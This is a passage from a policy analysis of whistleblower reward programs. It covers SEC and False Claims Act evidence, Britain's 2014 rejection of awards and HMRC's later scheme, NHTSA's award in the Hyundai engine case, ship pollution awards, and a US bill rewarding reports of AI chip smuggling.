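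The success rates are at least consistent with the model. According to figures cited by Casey and Niblett, by September 2009 the government had won a settlement or judgment in 1,076 of the 1,134 qui tam suits it had joined and 239 of the 3,920 it had declined. Overall, 26 percent of the suits succeeded, while the rough estimate for SEC tips is that one in 220 leads to an award. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many people who send tips are probably investors complaining about their own losses, and a tip can lead to a useful case that is too small for an award. Three-quarters of the qui tam suits still failed, so the cost of going to court does not reliably deter weak suits.

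Casey and Niblett accept that a design without lawsuits might be better if it screened claims as well as lawsuits do. The SEC might not need such a screen if its staff can dismiss most bad tips in a few minutes. Letting people submit tips for free would then bring in the insider with the $3 million case and add little work for the staff.

### Lawyers who choose the cases

Lawyers already screen some informants. A lawyer who works for a share of the award loses time and money on a hopeless case, so she has good reason to turn away people with weak cases. This applies to many SEC tips as well as lawsuits, because anonymous informants need a lawyer. The agency gets some free help, but private firms gain influence over which tips its staff take seriously.

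Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found the SEC program often broke its own rules, kept much of its work secret and had been very lucrative for law firms that hired former agency officials. Phillips & Cohen hired one such official, Sean McKessy, who is now a partner there.

Former SEC officials who represent whistleblowers know what evidence the staff need and how to present it, and they can probably accept only the strongest cases. Their clients would then do better than other informants even if the SEC showed no favoritism. They would also do better if staff paid more attention to tips from former colleagues. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to compare tips of similar quality from different lawyers, and the SEC doesn't publish the information needed to do that.

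The award money is concentrated in a few large awards, but this doesn't show whether the program is fair, since any fair system that pays a percentage of sanctions could produce the same pattern.

The SEC defends its secrecy by arguing that people would have less incentive to come forward if its orders could identify them. This is a good reason to remove the names of whistleblowers and companies, but a weaker reason to withhold the yearly total paid to clients of former officials, which would rarely identify anyone.

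### Complaints inside the company

Companies that lobbied against the program argued that it would undermine the internal reporting systems they had set up under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They said that if employees went straight to the SEC hoping for an award, employers would lose the chance to investigate and correct problems quickly.

Investors don't seem to have been very worried. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) studied share prices around 21 events leading up to the program and found that US companies did significantly better than foreign ones. Some of this may reflect news about the rest of Dodd-Frank, which Congress was debating at the same time. The same research found that the companies lobbying against the rules had weaker internal systems, with less emphasis on reporting by employees, according to CLS Blue Sky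 Blog. That makes their argument look self-serving but doesn't refute it, because employees are most likely to go elsewhere when their company's hotline is poor.

Companies can also respond to the threat by improving their hotlines. Berger and Lee point out that the SEC and the Justice Department place a high value on self-reporting, so managers have reason to find a problem before an informant does. Wiedman and Zhu found that after the program began, companies disclosed significantly fewer weaknesses in their financial controls and fewer in their compliance programs, including ethics hotlines. Companies write these disclosures themselves, so the decline could be partly due to less candor. Employees may also be afraid to use a hotline, even an impressive one.

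Evidence on what employees do comes mainly from False Claims Act cases. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not make relators less likely to complain internally first. This counts against the companies' prediction, but the finding covers only employees who went on to sue.

The data in that study and in Wiedman and Zhu's end by 2014, four years before the *Digital Realty* decision gave employees a new reason to contact the SEC first. If internal reporting has declined since 2018, the loss of legal protection may have contributed as much as the awards. Comparing the number of internal complaints at the same companies before 2011, between 2011 and 2018, and after 2018 would help separate the two effects.

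## Britain's case against rewards and its later tax scheme

British financial regulators also decided against paying whistleblowers, though unlike US companies, they had no obvious interest in opposing awards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial companies behave, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. After a parliamentary commission on banking standards raised the idea of awards, both sent officials to the United States in autumn 2013 to see how they worked. The officials met the SEC, the Justice Department, a whistleblower support group, and lawyers for both whistleblowers and companies. The FCA also lent the SEC a member of staff. In July 2014 the two regulators told Parliament in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* that they would not introduce awards.

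### The regulators' case

On practical grounds, the FCA and PRA argued first that awards would reach few whistleblowers. Fewer than 1 percent of their whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty. The regulators usually used the information to supervise a company more closely, so a scheme like the SEC's would have paid nothing to almost everyone who helped them. They also argued that such a scheme would need a complex and therefore costly administration and create work for lawyers. They reported that the American agencies had seen no significant increase in the number or quality of tips. And they warned that employees might bypass their companies' internal procedures just when the regulators were pressing banks to improve them.

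Confidentiality was also a problem, because an agency that has to hide an informant's identity can't warn her employer not to punish her unless she agrees to be identified.

The regulators also described several "moral and other hazards". Opportunists might pass on rumors that harmed innocent people. A trader might lure others into an insider trading conspiracy so that he could report them. In a criminal trial, the defense could point out that the main witness stood to profit. Many people in finance already have a regulatory duty to report wrongdoing, and the public might resent well-paid bankers collecting millions for doing it.

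Whistleblowers told the regulators that they would prefer better protection for everybody to large payments for a tiny minority. Their view is harder to dismiss than the British Bankers' Association's opposition, because awards are supposed to help whistleblowers. But the regulators probably heard mostly from people willing to speak up without being paid, since insiders who keep quiet for fear that reporting would ruin them don't usually join whistleblower organizations.

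### How the case has held up

The regulators visited when the SEC program was two years old and had paid only a handful of people. They were right that there was little evidence on awards in financial services, but that didn't justify their conclusion that awards would be unlikely to bring in more or better reports. Dyck and colleagues' health care figures already provided some evidence from outside finance, and Dey and colleagues' study of qui tam suits later added to it.

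The FCA got many more reports without paying for them. Its recorded cases rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013, and it expected another 30 percent rise in 2014, to about 1,200. Those rates imply about 420 cases in 2011. So a regulator can nearly triple its reports in three years without awards, although these figures don't measure how many serious cases it still missed.

The low success rate is also weaker evidence against rewards than it looks. If roughly one SEC tip in 220 leads to an award, the odds are no better than the British figure of just under 1 percent, yet the SEC program still seems to have deterred some fraud. The comparison is loose because the SEC counts many worthless tips. A small chance of a large award can change behavior, but the regulators were right that it does nothing for the other 219 people, some of whom lose their jobs.

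A later British study disputes most of the case against rewards. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), by a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, compares American and Canadian experience with the objections raised in Britain and Australia. It draws on interviews with officials, police and intelligence staff, whistleblowing lawyers, academics, and people from business and civil society in the four countries. RUSI's commentary *Money Talks* reports that the North American programs brought in more people with usable intelligence and recovered more money. Lockhart's summary of the research (2024) adds that they deterred crime and strengthened companies' compliance. But her briefing note, *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2024), concludes that awards work only within a wider framework that protects and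 compensates all whistleblowers.

Interviews are a good way to learn whether investigators find paid tips useful, which published statistics rarely show, but they measure deterrence poorly. Some interviewees, such as lawyers who represent whistleblowers, also have a stake in awards. The findings on deterrence are more convincing where they match Berger and Lee's statistical work.

The cost argument is hard to assess because the regulators gave no figure. The SEC's review process is elaborate, but by September 2024 violators had paid at least $7.3 billion in the cases that produced awards. The program would lose money only if it were extremely expensive to administer or the tips were nearly worthless.

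The American evidence doesn't suggest that awards have led to large numbers of malicious accusations, though the SEC receives thousands of useless tips. The British regulators gave no example of entrapment. An agency can reduce the risk of entrapment by refusing to pay anyone who planned the violation, and both the SEC and the British tax authority have rules against such payments. Larger awards haven't visibly discouraged American relators from complaining internally first.

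### Whether money displaces the moral motive

The regulators' objection to paying people for doing their duty is partly about fairness, but researchers can also test whether awards discourage some reporting. An employee who would have reported because it was right may feel that an award makes reporting a transaction rather than a moral act, and then decide that the award is too small.

The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel looked for this effect in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They asked a large panel of employees to imagine discovering illegal conduct at work and say how likely they would be to report it. Different groups read about different legal rules, such as protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a fine for staying silent, or a small or large award. A large award made people more willing to report conduct they found only mildly offensive. Awards added little when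 people found the conduct seriously offensive, and a small award could make them less willing to report than no award at all.

The insider's bet from earlier in this account shows how that could happen. Suppose reporting would cost her $250,000 and she values doing the right thing at $260,000, so she reports without an award. Now an agency offers an award worth $20,000 to her on average, and the offer halves the value she puts on doing the right thing, to $130,000. Before costs, reporting is now worth only $150,000 to her, so she stays quiet. If the expected award were $200,000, that total would be $330,000 and she would report, because an award backfires only if it is worth less than the motive it drives out.

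But Feldman and Lobel's participants were answering a survey, so they could say that they would report a serious crime, or that money wouldn't sway them, with nothing at stake. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo used real payments in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020). In their laboratory experiment, a manager could break the rules in a way that benefited the firm and harmed members of the public, and employees could report it. The researchers varied whether an informant received a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval, and how aware the public was of the harm.

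Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report and didn't noticeably weaken the motive that came from other people's opinions. Public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public didn't.

The laboratory result is better evidence of whether people respond to money, because the participants were actually paid. But students in a laboratory stand to lose a few dollars rather than a career, and the harm is mild compared with that of a dangerous medicine. The two studies don't really contradict each other, since Feldman and Lobel found the problem mainly with small awards for reporting conduct that people already found outrageous. In practice, this means a reward program should pay a substantial amount or nothing.

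### The tax authority starts paying more

Britain already paid some informants. The 2014 note acknowledged that the police, the competition authority and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), all did so, but it distinguished these confidential sources from whistleblowers. In the 2024–25 tax year HMRC received 164,670 anonymous tips and paid informants a total of £852,438, or about £5 for each tip received, according to MoneyWeek's *HMRC rewarded tax informants with £850,000*.

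The number of tips had risen by almost 9 percent, while payments had fallen by 13 percent. The accountancy firm Price Bailey, quoted in Tax Journal's *Tax fraud tip offs hit record high*, took this as a sign that HMRC was receiving more useless tips and fewer valuable ones. It warned that bigger awards could make the problem worse. But the totals are so small that one or two cases could account for the fall in payments.

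HMRC launched its Strengthened Reward Scheme on November 26, 2025. Under HMRC's guidance, *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant whose information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million in tax can receive 15 to 30 percent of that tax, excluding penalties and interest. An older scheme still covers smaller cases. At the lowest rate, a single award on £5.7 million in tax would exceed everything HMRC paid informants in 2024–25.

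The percentages resemble the American ones, but an informant is much less certain of being paid. HMRC may decide to pay nothing even if she meets every condition, much as the SEC could under its old bounty for insider trading tips. It won't pay her if she reports anonymously. It also won't pay if it "may already" have known the information or could have found it through routine work, which she can't check. HMRC won't discuss the report with her afterward, and years may pass before she hears anything. In 2014 the FCA and PRA warned that someone risking her career for an award would need to be confident of receiving it, and this scheme gives her little reason for confidence.

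HMRC also refuses to pay anyone who is legally required to disclose the information or legally forbidden from disclosing it. This deals with the objection to paying people for doing their duty, but it may exclude some of the best witnesses. British accountants and bankers often have a legal duty to report suspected money laundering, which can include handling the proceeds of tax evasion. Yet HMRC's *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants* promotes a webinar for accountants and lawyers, and quotes an HMRC director who describes the scheme as an incentive for them. Professionals may therefore need legal advice on whether they qualify for a reward.

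HMRC's published materials don't include a count of reports or awards under the new scheme. A year is too short to judge it because HMRC pays only after it has collected the tax and resolved the case. According to *IFA Magazine*, the law firm Pinsent Masons used HMRC data to estimate that about 1,200 investigations a year collect enough to qualify. That is an upper limit on how many could lead to awards, since HMRC could have opened most of those investigations without an informant. If one in 50 involved an eligible informant, HMRC would owe at least £5.4 million a year, more than six times what it paid in 2024–25.

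*IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme* (2026) reports an October statement in which the US tax agency said it had shared its expertise with HMRC. HMRC's chief executive thanked the agency for helping to develop the program.

### The Serious Fraud Office wants to follow

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its former director, Nick Ephgrave, campaigned for awards from his first speech in February 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, he said around 700 British whistleblowers had reportedly gone to US authorities since 2012, attracted by the money. Ashurst's *Research suggests that paying whistleblowers works* records that he called the case for reform "unanswerable" when RUSI launched Lockhart's report that December.

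The 700 people are decent evidence against the idea that British insiders find awards distasteful. They are weaker evidence that Britain is losing cases, because some may also have told British agencies, and others may have worked for companies that American agencies were better placed to pursue. They average fewer than 60 a year over 12 years.

David Lammy promised whistleblower awards in May 2024, shortly before becoming foreign secretary, but Labour left whistleblowing reform out of its manifesto and its first legislative program (WilmerHale, *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package*, 2024). After a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, the government opened a consultation that runs from October 12, 2026 to January 8, 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). Informants could qualify wherever they live and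 wherever the information comes from. The government is also asking who should be eligible, whether to cap awards, and whether to create offenses of making false reports and harassing whistleblowers (Ward-Brennan, *'Moral hazard'*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, Britain formally offers substantial awards for tax information and is still designing awards for information on corporate crime. Ephgrave left the SFO earlier in the year, and Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* reports that lawyers expect the plans to shape the choice of his successor. White-collar crime lawyers quoted in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) called the change "inevitable". The scheme would belong to the SFO, so the FCA and PRA could continue refusing to pay.

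### Objections that better rules can't remove

Most of the 2014 objections concern how a reward program is designed. Careful eligibility rules can deal with entrapment and with people whose jobs already require them to report wrongdoing. Giving whistleblowers credit for internal complaints can protect company procedures, and stronger employment law can help the many whistleblowers who will never receive an award. Making it an offense to knowingly file a false report would deter liars, but it might also deter nervous, honest insiders with incomplete evidence.

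The problem of the paid witness is different, because it arises whenever the informant has to testify. It matters little to HMRC, which can often collect unpaid tax without a criminal trial, but a great deal to the SFO, which has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Jo Mackie, a lawyer quoted by Ward-Brennan, thinks the scheme is "fundamentally flawed" because the defense will always be able to question a paid informant's motives. That seems too strong, because an insider may help most by telling investigators which documents to seize, and the reward doesn't make those documents less credible. But according to *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (Hodge, 2026), the government plans to reward information that leads to a corporate conviction, so any informant who testifies would have a direct stake in the verdict. Rewarding useful information whatever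 the verdict would weaken the defense's argument, but the government would sometimes have to pay without a fine to fund the reward.

The other surviving objection is that nobody should get rich by doing a duty. Evidence about fraud can't settle that. A cap on awards is the obvious compromise, but it could easily make them too small. If the SFO capped awards at £250,000, an insider with a one-in-ten chance of success could expect at most £25,000 on average, far too little to compensate a senior banker for losing her career. It might also be the kind of small award that did worse than no award in Feldman and Lobel's survey.

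## Rewards for car defects and ship pollution

Two American laws offer awards to people who report defective cars or pollution from ships. The car law borrows much of its design from the SEC program. The ship law enforces an international treaty, often against foreign companies.

### A reward program for the car industry

On November 20, 2014, a Senate committee held a hearing on faulty air bags made by the supplier Takata. The same day, Senators John Thune and Bill Nelson introduced a bill to pay whistleblowers in the car industry. It became law in December 2015 as the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, now runs the program. Thune thought insiders could help identify problems before anyone was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2023).

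The terms appear in the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections*. An informant can claim an award if her original information leads to an action with sanctions over $1 million. As at the SEC, the award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. But the car program is stricter in several ways:

- NHTSA can pay nothing even if she meets every condition.
- She must work for a carmaker, parts supplier or dealership, or have a contract with one. An independent engineer who studies crashed cars can't claim.
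- If her employer has a reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, she must normally use it first, which the SEC doesn't require. She can skip this step if she reasonably expects retaliation anyway or believes that the company already knows.
- She gets nothing for repeating facts that another whistleblower has already given NHTSA.

### The Hyundai and Kia engines

Kim Gwang-ho joined Hyundai as an engineer in 1991 and moved in 2015 to the team in South Korea that handled recall decisions. That year Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata sedans in the United States because manufacturing flaws could make the engine stall. Kim believed that the engine's design was also at fault, which would mean repairing many more cars at great expense. He based this belief on an internal report from his team to management, according to the Taipei Times (2017). In the worst failures, broken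 parts punctured the engine block, and the leaking oil caught fire.

Kim raised his concerns inside the company without success. In August 2016 he went to Washington and reported the problem to NHTSA, eventually handing over 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other faults. Hyundai denied his allegations and fired him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets. A South Korean government body ordered the company to reinstate him, but Hyundai disputed the order. Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him, says he also faced a criminal complaint and raids on his home before the authorities dropped the case.

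In May 2017, NHTSA opened separate investigations into whether Hyundai and its sister company Kia had waited too long to make further recalls, which both had by then announced. Kim helped for several years by giving interviews, supplying more documents and explaining how the Korean parent company made decisions. In November 2020, the two carmakers agreed to penalties of $210 million, only part of which was cash, for recalling 1.6 million vehicles late and giving NHTSA inaccurate information.

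| | Hyundai | Kia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid immediately | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| To be spent on safety improvements | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Due only after further violations | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

Kim asked for 30 percent of the first two rows, or $41.1 million, plus a share of the third if the companies ever had to pay it. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded him 30 percent of the first row, or $24.3 million. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* explains that the law allows awards only from money the government has collected. In some other settlements the government had collected 30 percent or less of the total penalty, so Kim's method could have produced an award there larger than the money available to pay it. NHTSA also promised him 30 percent of any safety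 money the companies failed to spend and had to hand over.

This is a sensible reading of the statute, but it means that each dollar moved from cash to safety spending reduces the whistleblower's award by up to 30 cents, even if the spending helps drivers more than a payment to the government would. The test facility that Hyundai had to build as part of the settlement may well be an example. Lawyers for whistleblowers later complained that NHTSA could use such spending requirements to hold down awards. The agency denied that purpose and said the requirements can help keep a company within the law. Kim's award came to less than 12 percent of the headline penalty, so an insider who estimates a future award from press reports of past penalties will probably expect too much.

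In an interview carried in NDTV's *Hyundai Whistleblower, $24 Million In Hand, Plans To Help Others Speak Up* (2021), Kim told Reuters that the compensation he expected from the American program outweighed what he had to sacrifice in South Korea. He had learned about the law from training that Hyundai provided. He went to Washington expecting an award even though NHTSA had never paid one and had not yet written rules for doing so.

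### An award needs a broken duty

NHTSA penalized Hyundai and Kia for late recalls and inaccurate reports, not for designing a bad engine. In 2024 it similarly fined Ford $165 million for recalling cars with defective rearview cameras too late and providing incomplete information about them.

A carmaker that discovers a deadly defect and promptly reports it has not broken these rules. An engineer who persuades her employer to report promptly may save more lives than one who exposes a cover-up years later, but she gets no award because the carmaker pays no penalty. She also gets no award for reporting a hazard that no safety standard or reporting duty covers. Leder-Luis's criticism that the False Claims Act pays nothing for prevention applies here too.

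The award also depends on which law the government uses. Under the program's final rule, only penalties under the car safety law count. If the Justice Department prosecutes the same cover-up as wire fraud, the whistleblower gets no share of the fine or of compensation paid to victims. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents whistleblowers, warned that prosecutors have tended to prefer the general criminal code. NHTSA acknowledged the concern but said the statute required the limit. A whistleblower can't control which charge prosecutors bring, and she can't know it when she decides whether to report.

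### Nine years without final rules

Congress gave NHTSA 18 months, until June 2017, to write rules for the program. The agency didn't propose them until April 2023 and adopted them on December 17, 2024, nine years after the law passed. They took effect in January 2025, but Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025) notes that NHTSA put off enforcing them until March 20 so the new administration's officials could review them.

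Kim didn't have to wait for the rules, because Congress had allowed awards before they were ready. The rules give a whistleblower 90 days to claim an award after NHTSA announces a penalty, and they allow people who work abroad or have left the company to qualify. They also leave NHTSA free to refuse an award to someone who meets all the conditions. Stephen Kohn, a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, told Whistleblower Network News that this discretion still worried him a good deal.

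NHTSA had received more than 150 whistleblower submissions by April 2023. Its *Whistleblower Program* page lists one award, the payment to Kim. Some of the other submissions probably helped the agency without leading to the penalty of more than $1 million that an award requires. The missing rules may have discouraged cautious insiders, but if few safety cases end in large cash penalties, prompt rules wouldn't have produced many more awards.

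### Enforcing a treaty from the engine room

The ship program has paid far more people than the car program. The United States applies MARPOL, an international treaty against pollution from ships, through the 1980 Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018) makes a knowing violation a felony and lets the judge pay up to half of the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction. It sets no minimum award and no $1 million threshold.

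Most of the cases concern oily waste. Oily water collects in the bilge, at the bottom of the ship. The crew is supposed to run it through a separator that removes the oil, and to record what happened to it in an oil record book. Some crews instead use a hose or pipe to bypass the separator and pump the waste straight into the sea. Seafarers call this bypass a magic pipe. Using one saves time and trouble, and nobody outside the ship is likely to see it.

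In April 2014, crew members of the gas carrier *Marigola* approached Coast Guard inspectors at the Port of Tampa with a video of a pipe that ran from the bilge piping to a valve on the boiler. Waste could leave the ship through that valve. The Italian owner, Carbofin, had to pay $2.75 million, according to gCaptain's *Recent APPS Case Shows Importance of Whistleblowers* (2015).

In January 2014 a crewman on the *Selene Leader*, a 600-foot cargo ship operated by the Japanese company Hachiuma Steamship, filmed the ship illegally discharging oily waste and gave the video to the Coast Guard. During the inspection that followed, the chief engineer tried to hide the discharges by falsifying the oil record book, destroying documents, lying to the investigators and telling his subordinates to lie. Metroforensics' *Whistleblower awarded $250,000 for helping U.S. Coast Guard catch polluter* (2015)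 reports that Hachiuma pleaded guilty and a judge ordered it to pay $1.8 million. The crewman received $250,000.

The false log is so important because American courts usually have no power over a foreign ship that dumps oil in the middle of the ocean, but they do have power over one that arrives in an American port with a false record of what it did there. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, without the lying, the United States would have no jurisdiction unless the pollution took place in its own waters. Officers on a ship that has dumped oil must therefore either admit in the log to breaking the treaty or make a false entry, which becomes a crime as soon as the ship reaches America.

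Inspectors would struggle to prove the lie on their own, because officers can take the pipe apart before the ship docks and show a log that looks in order. A video or photograph taken at sea contradicts the log. Salvador Lopez had hundreds of photographs on his phone when an inspector boarded his ship on its first visit to the United States. While the chief engineer was leading the inspector through routine tests, Lopez handed over a note saying he had a secret to share (Emery 2012, *New York Times*). Two companies pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.2 million each, and Lopez could receive up to $925,000.

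### What crew members have earned

| Case | Penalty | People paid | Award per person | Awards as share of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas Shipholding Group, 2007 | $37 million | 12 | $437,500 | 14% |
| Shipowner in Washington state, 2007 | $750,000 | 1 | $250,000 | 33% |
| Hachiuma Steamship, 2015 | $1.8 million | 1 | $250,000 | 14% |
| Diana Wilhelmsen, 2021 | $2 million | 3 | $150,000 | 23% |

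The figures for the first case come from the Center for Public Integrity, those for the second from Marine Link's *Ship Owner Fined, Whistleblower Rewarded* (2007), and those for the last from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*. The crewman in the second case received the legal maximum, half of a $500,000 fine. A further $250,000 was a community service payment, which the court didn't share with him. Prosecutors often combine several kinds of payment in one settlement, so awards tend to be a smaller share of the total than of the fine.

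The National Whistleblower Center's *Act To Prevent Pollution From Ships Whistleblower FAQ* counts 205 whistleblowers who received about $33 million between 1993 and 2017, in cases that brought in more than $270 million. It gives the average award as 28.8 percent, but $33 million is only about 12 percent of $270 million. The gap could come from payments that courts can't share with whistleblowers and from a few huge penalties with small award percentages, like the one against Overseas Shipholding.

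The average whistleblower received about $161,000, which is very small by the SEC's standards but probably several years' pay for many seafarers. The crewman in the Washington case could not have won an SEC award, because the penalty was below the SEC's $1 million threshold.

Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) used court records to count how many of 100 prosecutions depended on whistleblowers. The Justice Department had earlier given a lower figure, saying that more than half of its oily waste cases began with whistleblowers' reports. The 76% figure comes from an outlet that campaigns for whistleblower awards, and it may include cases in which inspectors were already suspicious before the crew talked. Neither figure covers ships that were never caught.

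Still, crew reports probably add more in ship pollution cases than tips do in finance. Auditors, analysts and short sellers can find traces of accounting fraud, but when a ship pumps oil overboard at night, hundreds of miles from land, there is very little for anyone outside the crew to discover. We can't tell from the figures how much dumping the awards have deterred, or how many crew members reported a violation and received nothing.

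Crew members also take unusual risks, because they live aboard with the people they accuse. In the Overseas Shipholding case, one man kept a journal hidden inside another book. The company was sending an engineer home to the Philippines after he alleged wrongdoing, and he reached the Coast Guard with help from a night clerk at a North Carolina hotel. Another engineer made contact from an internet café.

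### Shipowners' objections

Shipowners complain that awards encourage crews to delay reporting pollution. International safety rules require each company to name a person ashore whom the crew can contact about problems. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) argues that some crew members withhold their information from this person until the ship calls at an American port. In a few cases, they had collected evidence for months. Meanwhile, the ship keeps polluting and the owner loses the chance to stop it.

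The complaint has some merit. A seafarer who reports in a country that offers no reward may lose his job and get nothing in return, so he has good reason to wait and report in the United States. Judges could use their discretion to reduce awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC does. But some of the waiting is probably necessary. One photograph of a pipe proves little about a log that covers many voyages, and a crew member who calls the office too early may be sent home while the chief engineer removes the evidence.

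A more serious danger is that someone could stage a violation by fitting a pipe himself, filming it and reporting it at the next American port. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore warns companies that a shipowner can be guilty of breaking MARPOL even if it knew nothing of what the crew did. The car law bars awards to anyone who deliberately causes a violation without the company's direction, but the ship law's award clause has no such exclusion and leaves the decision to the judge.

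But a convincing fake would be hard to produce, because the American offense requires a knowing violation. If a junior crewman secretly rigged a hose, the officers who kept the log would believe their false entries, and prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone had lied. A chief engineer could falsify the log himself, but he would then be reporting his own crime. The cases described above also include guilty pleas by the companies and, on the *Selene Leader*, a cover-up by a senior officer, which would be difficult for an informant to invent. An explicit exclusion like the one in the car law would do little harm to honest informants.

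Defense lawyers have also attacked how the government treats crews. Winston & Strawn describes a meeting at which defense lawyers accused the Coast Guard of intimidating and deceiving seafarers, and objected that the government kept foreign crew members in the United States for many months. The Justice Department's representative replied that the government had to keep them there. These long stays are a hardship for the witnesses, including those who did nothing wrong and may never receive an award.

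The department argued in a court brief that the awards reflect "the realities of life at sea", a passage that a whistleblower lawyer quoted in slides for the Environmental Law Institute (2019). The department said that an award compensates a crew member for the risk and may encourage people on other ships to come forward. Awards can encourage others only if seafarers hear about them, which is plausible in a trade where people change ships often.

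### Something within reach

The ship program can enforce a treaty against foreigners because the violator brings a valuable ship into an American port with the evidence on board, including the pipes, the log and the witnesses. PolicyRisk's *Penalties for Violations* explains that the law also makes the ship itself liable, so the government can sue it in federal court. A company in Japan or Italy can't easily ignore a fine when its ship is in Tampa, and it probably also wants to keep trading with the United States.

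The Hyundai reward was possible for a similar reason. Kim was a Korean employee with documents from a Korean head office, but the carmakers sold vehicles through American companies that NHTSA could penalize. If Hyundai had sold no cars in the United States, there would have been no American penalty for him to share, however accurate his information was.

Awards under the American law can do little about a ship that never visits the United States, however good its crew's photographs are, and an owner could send its worst ships elsewhere. Awards for reporting breaches of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if the violator were a government or a company with no assets abroad. A country could still pay for the information out of its own budget, but the violator would pay no fine that might deter the next breach.

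## The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: rewards for reporting chip smuggling

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act is a bill to pay people who report violations of US export controls, which limit what goods companies may send to which countries. The Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026, but it had apparently not become law by early December. It covers all controlled exports, though its sponsors mainly want to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. The awards would come out of fines collected by the US, as they do under the ship pollution law, but a chip smuggler can more easily stay beyond the reach of US authorities.

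### How the chips reach China

US rules block sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, so smugglers buy them through other countries. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each done deals worth over $100 million. According to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China.

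Much of the recent attention has gone to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In fall 2023 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers shipped them without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

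Prosecutors are now investigating and, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), are treating Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips. Whatever the investigators conclude, a business that size needs salespeople, accountants and freight handlers, and some of them would probably know where the servers went.

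The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is small for the job, with a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025. It has few officers abroad to check how buyers use controlled goods, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 41–3 vote for a bill to add more. BIS can also miss very large violations. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million pieces of AI chip silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IAPS points out that this came to light only because an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart.

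### Who could claim an award

*SA 5445* (Rounds, 2026) replaced the bill's entire text on the day of the vote. The version that passed, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would let almost anyone claim an award, including foreign nationals and outsiders such as the analysts who took the Huawei chip apart. It would exclude federal employees who report as part of their job and people on certain US sanctions and trade blacklists. As at the SEC, the information must be original, and the informant must submit it under penalty of perjury to receive an award.

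The sponsors modeled the bill on the SEC program, but the House and Senate versions depart from it in different ways. The House column in the table follows *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026), which Representative Thomas Kean filed in June.

| | SEC program | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | 10–30% of money collected | 10–30% of fine collected | 10–30% of fine collected |
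| Minimum case | Sanctions over $1 million | None | Fine over $1 million |
| Must the agency pay? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymous reports | Only through a lawyer | With or without a lawyer | With or without a lawyer |
| Deadline for judging a report | None | 60 days | 60 days |
| Protection for purely internal complaints | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Ban on obstructing reports | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the Senate's bill, Commerce "may" pay an award, so it could refuse one to somebody who met every condition, and the bill doesn't provide for an appeal. British tax informants and American car whistleblowers face the same uncertainty, which weakens the incentive most for insiders with the most to lose.

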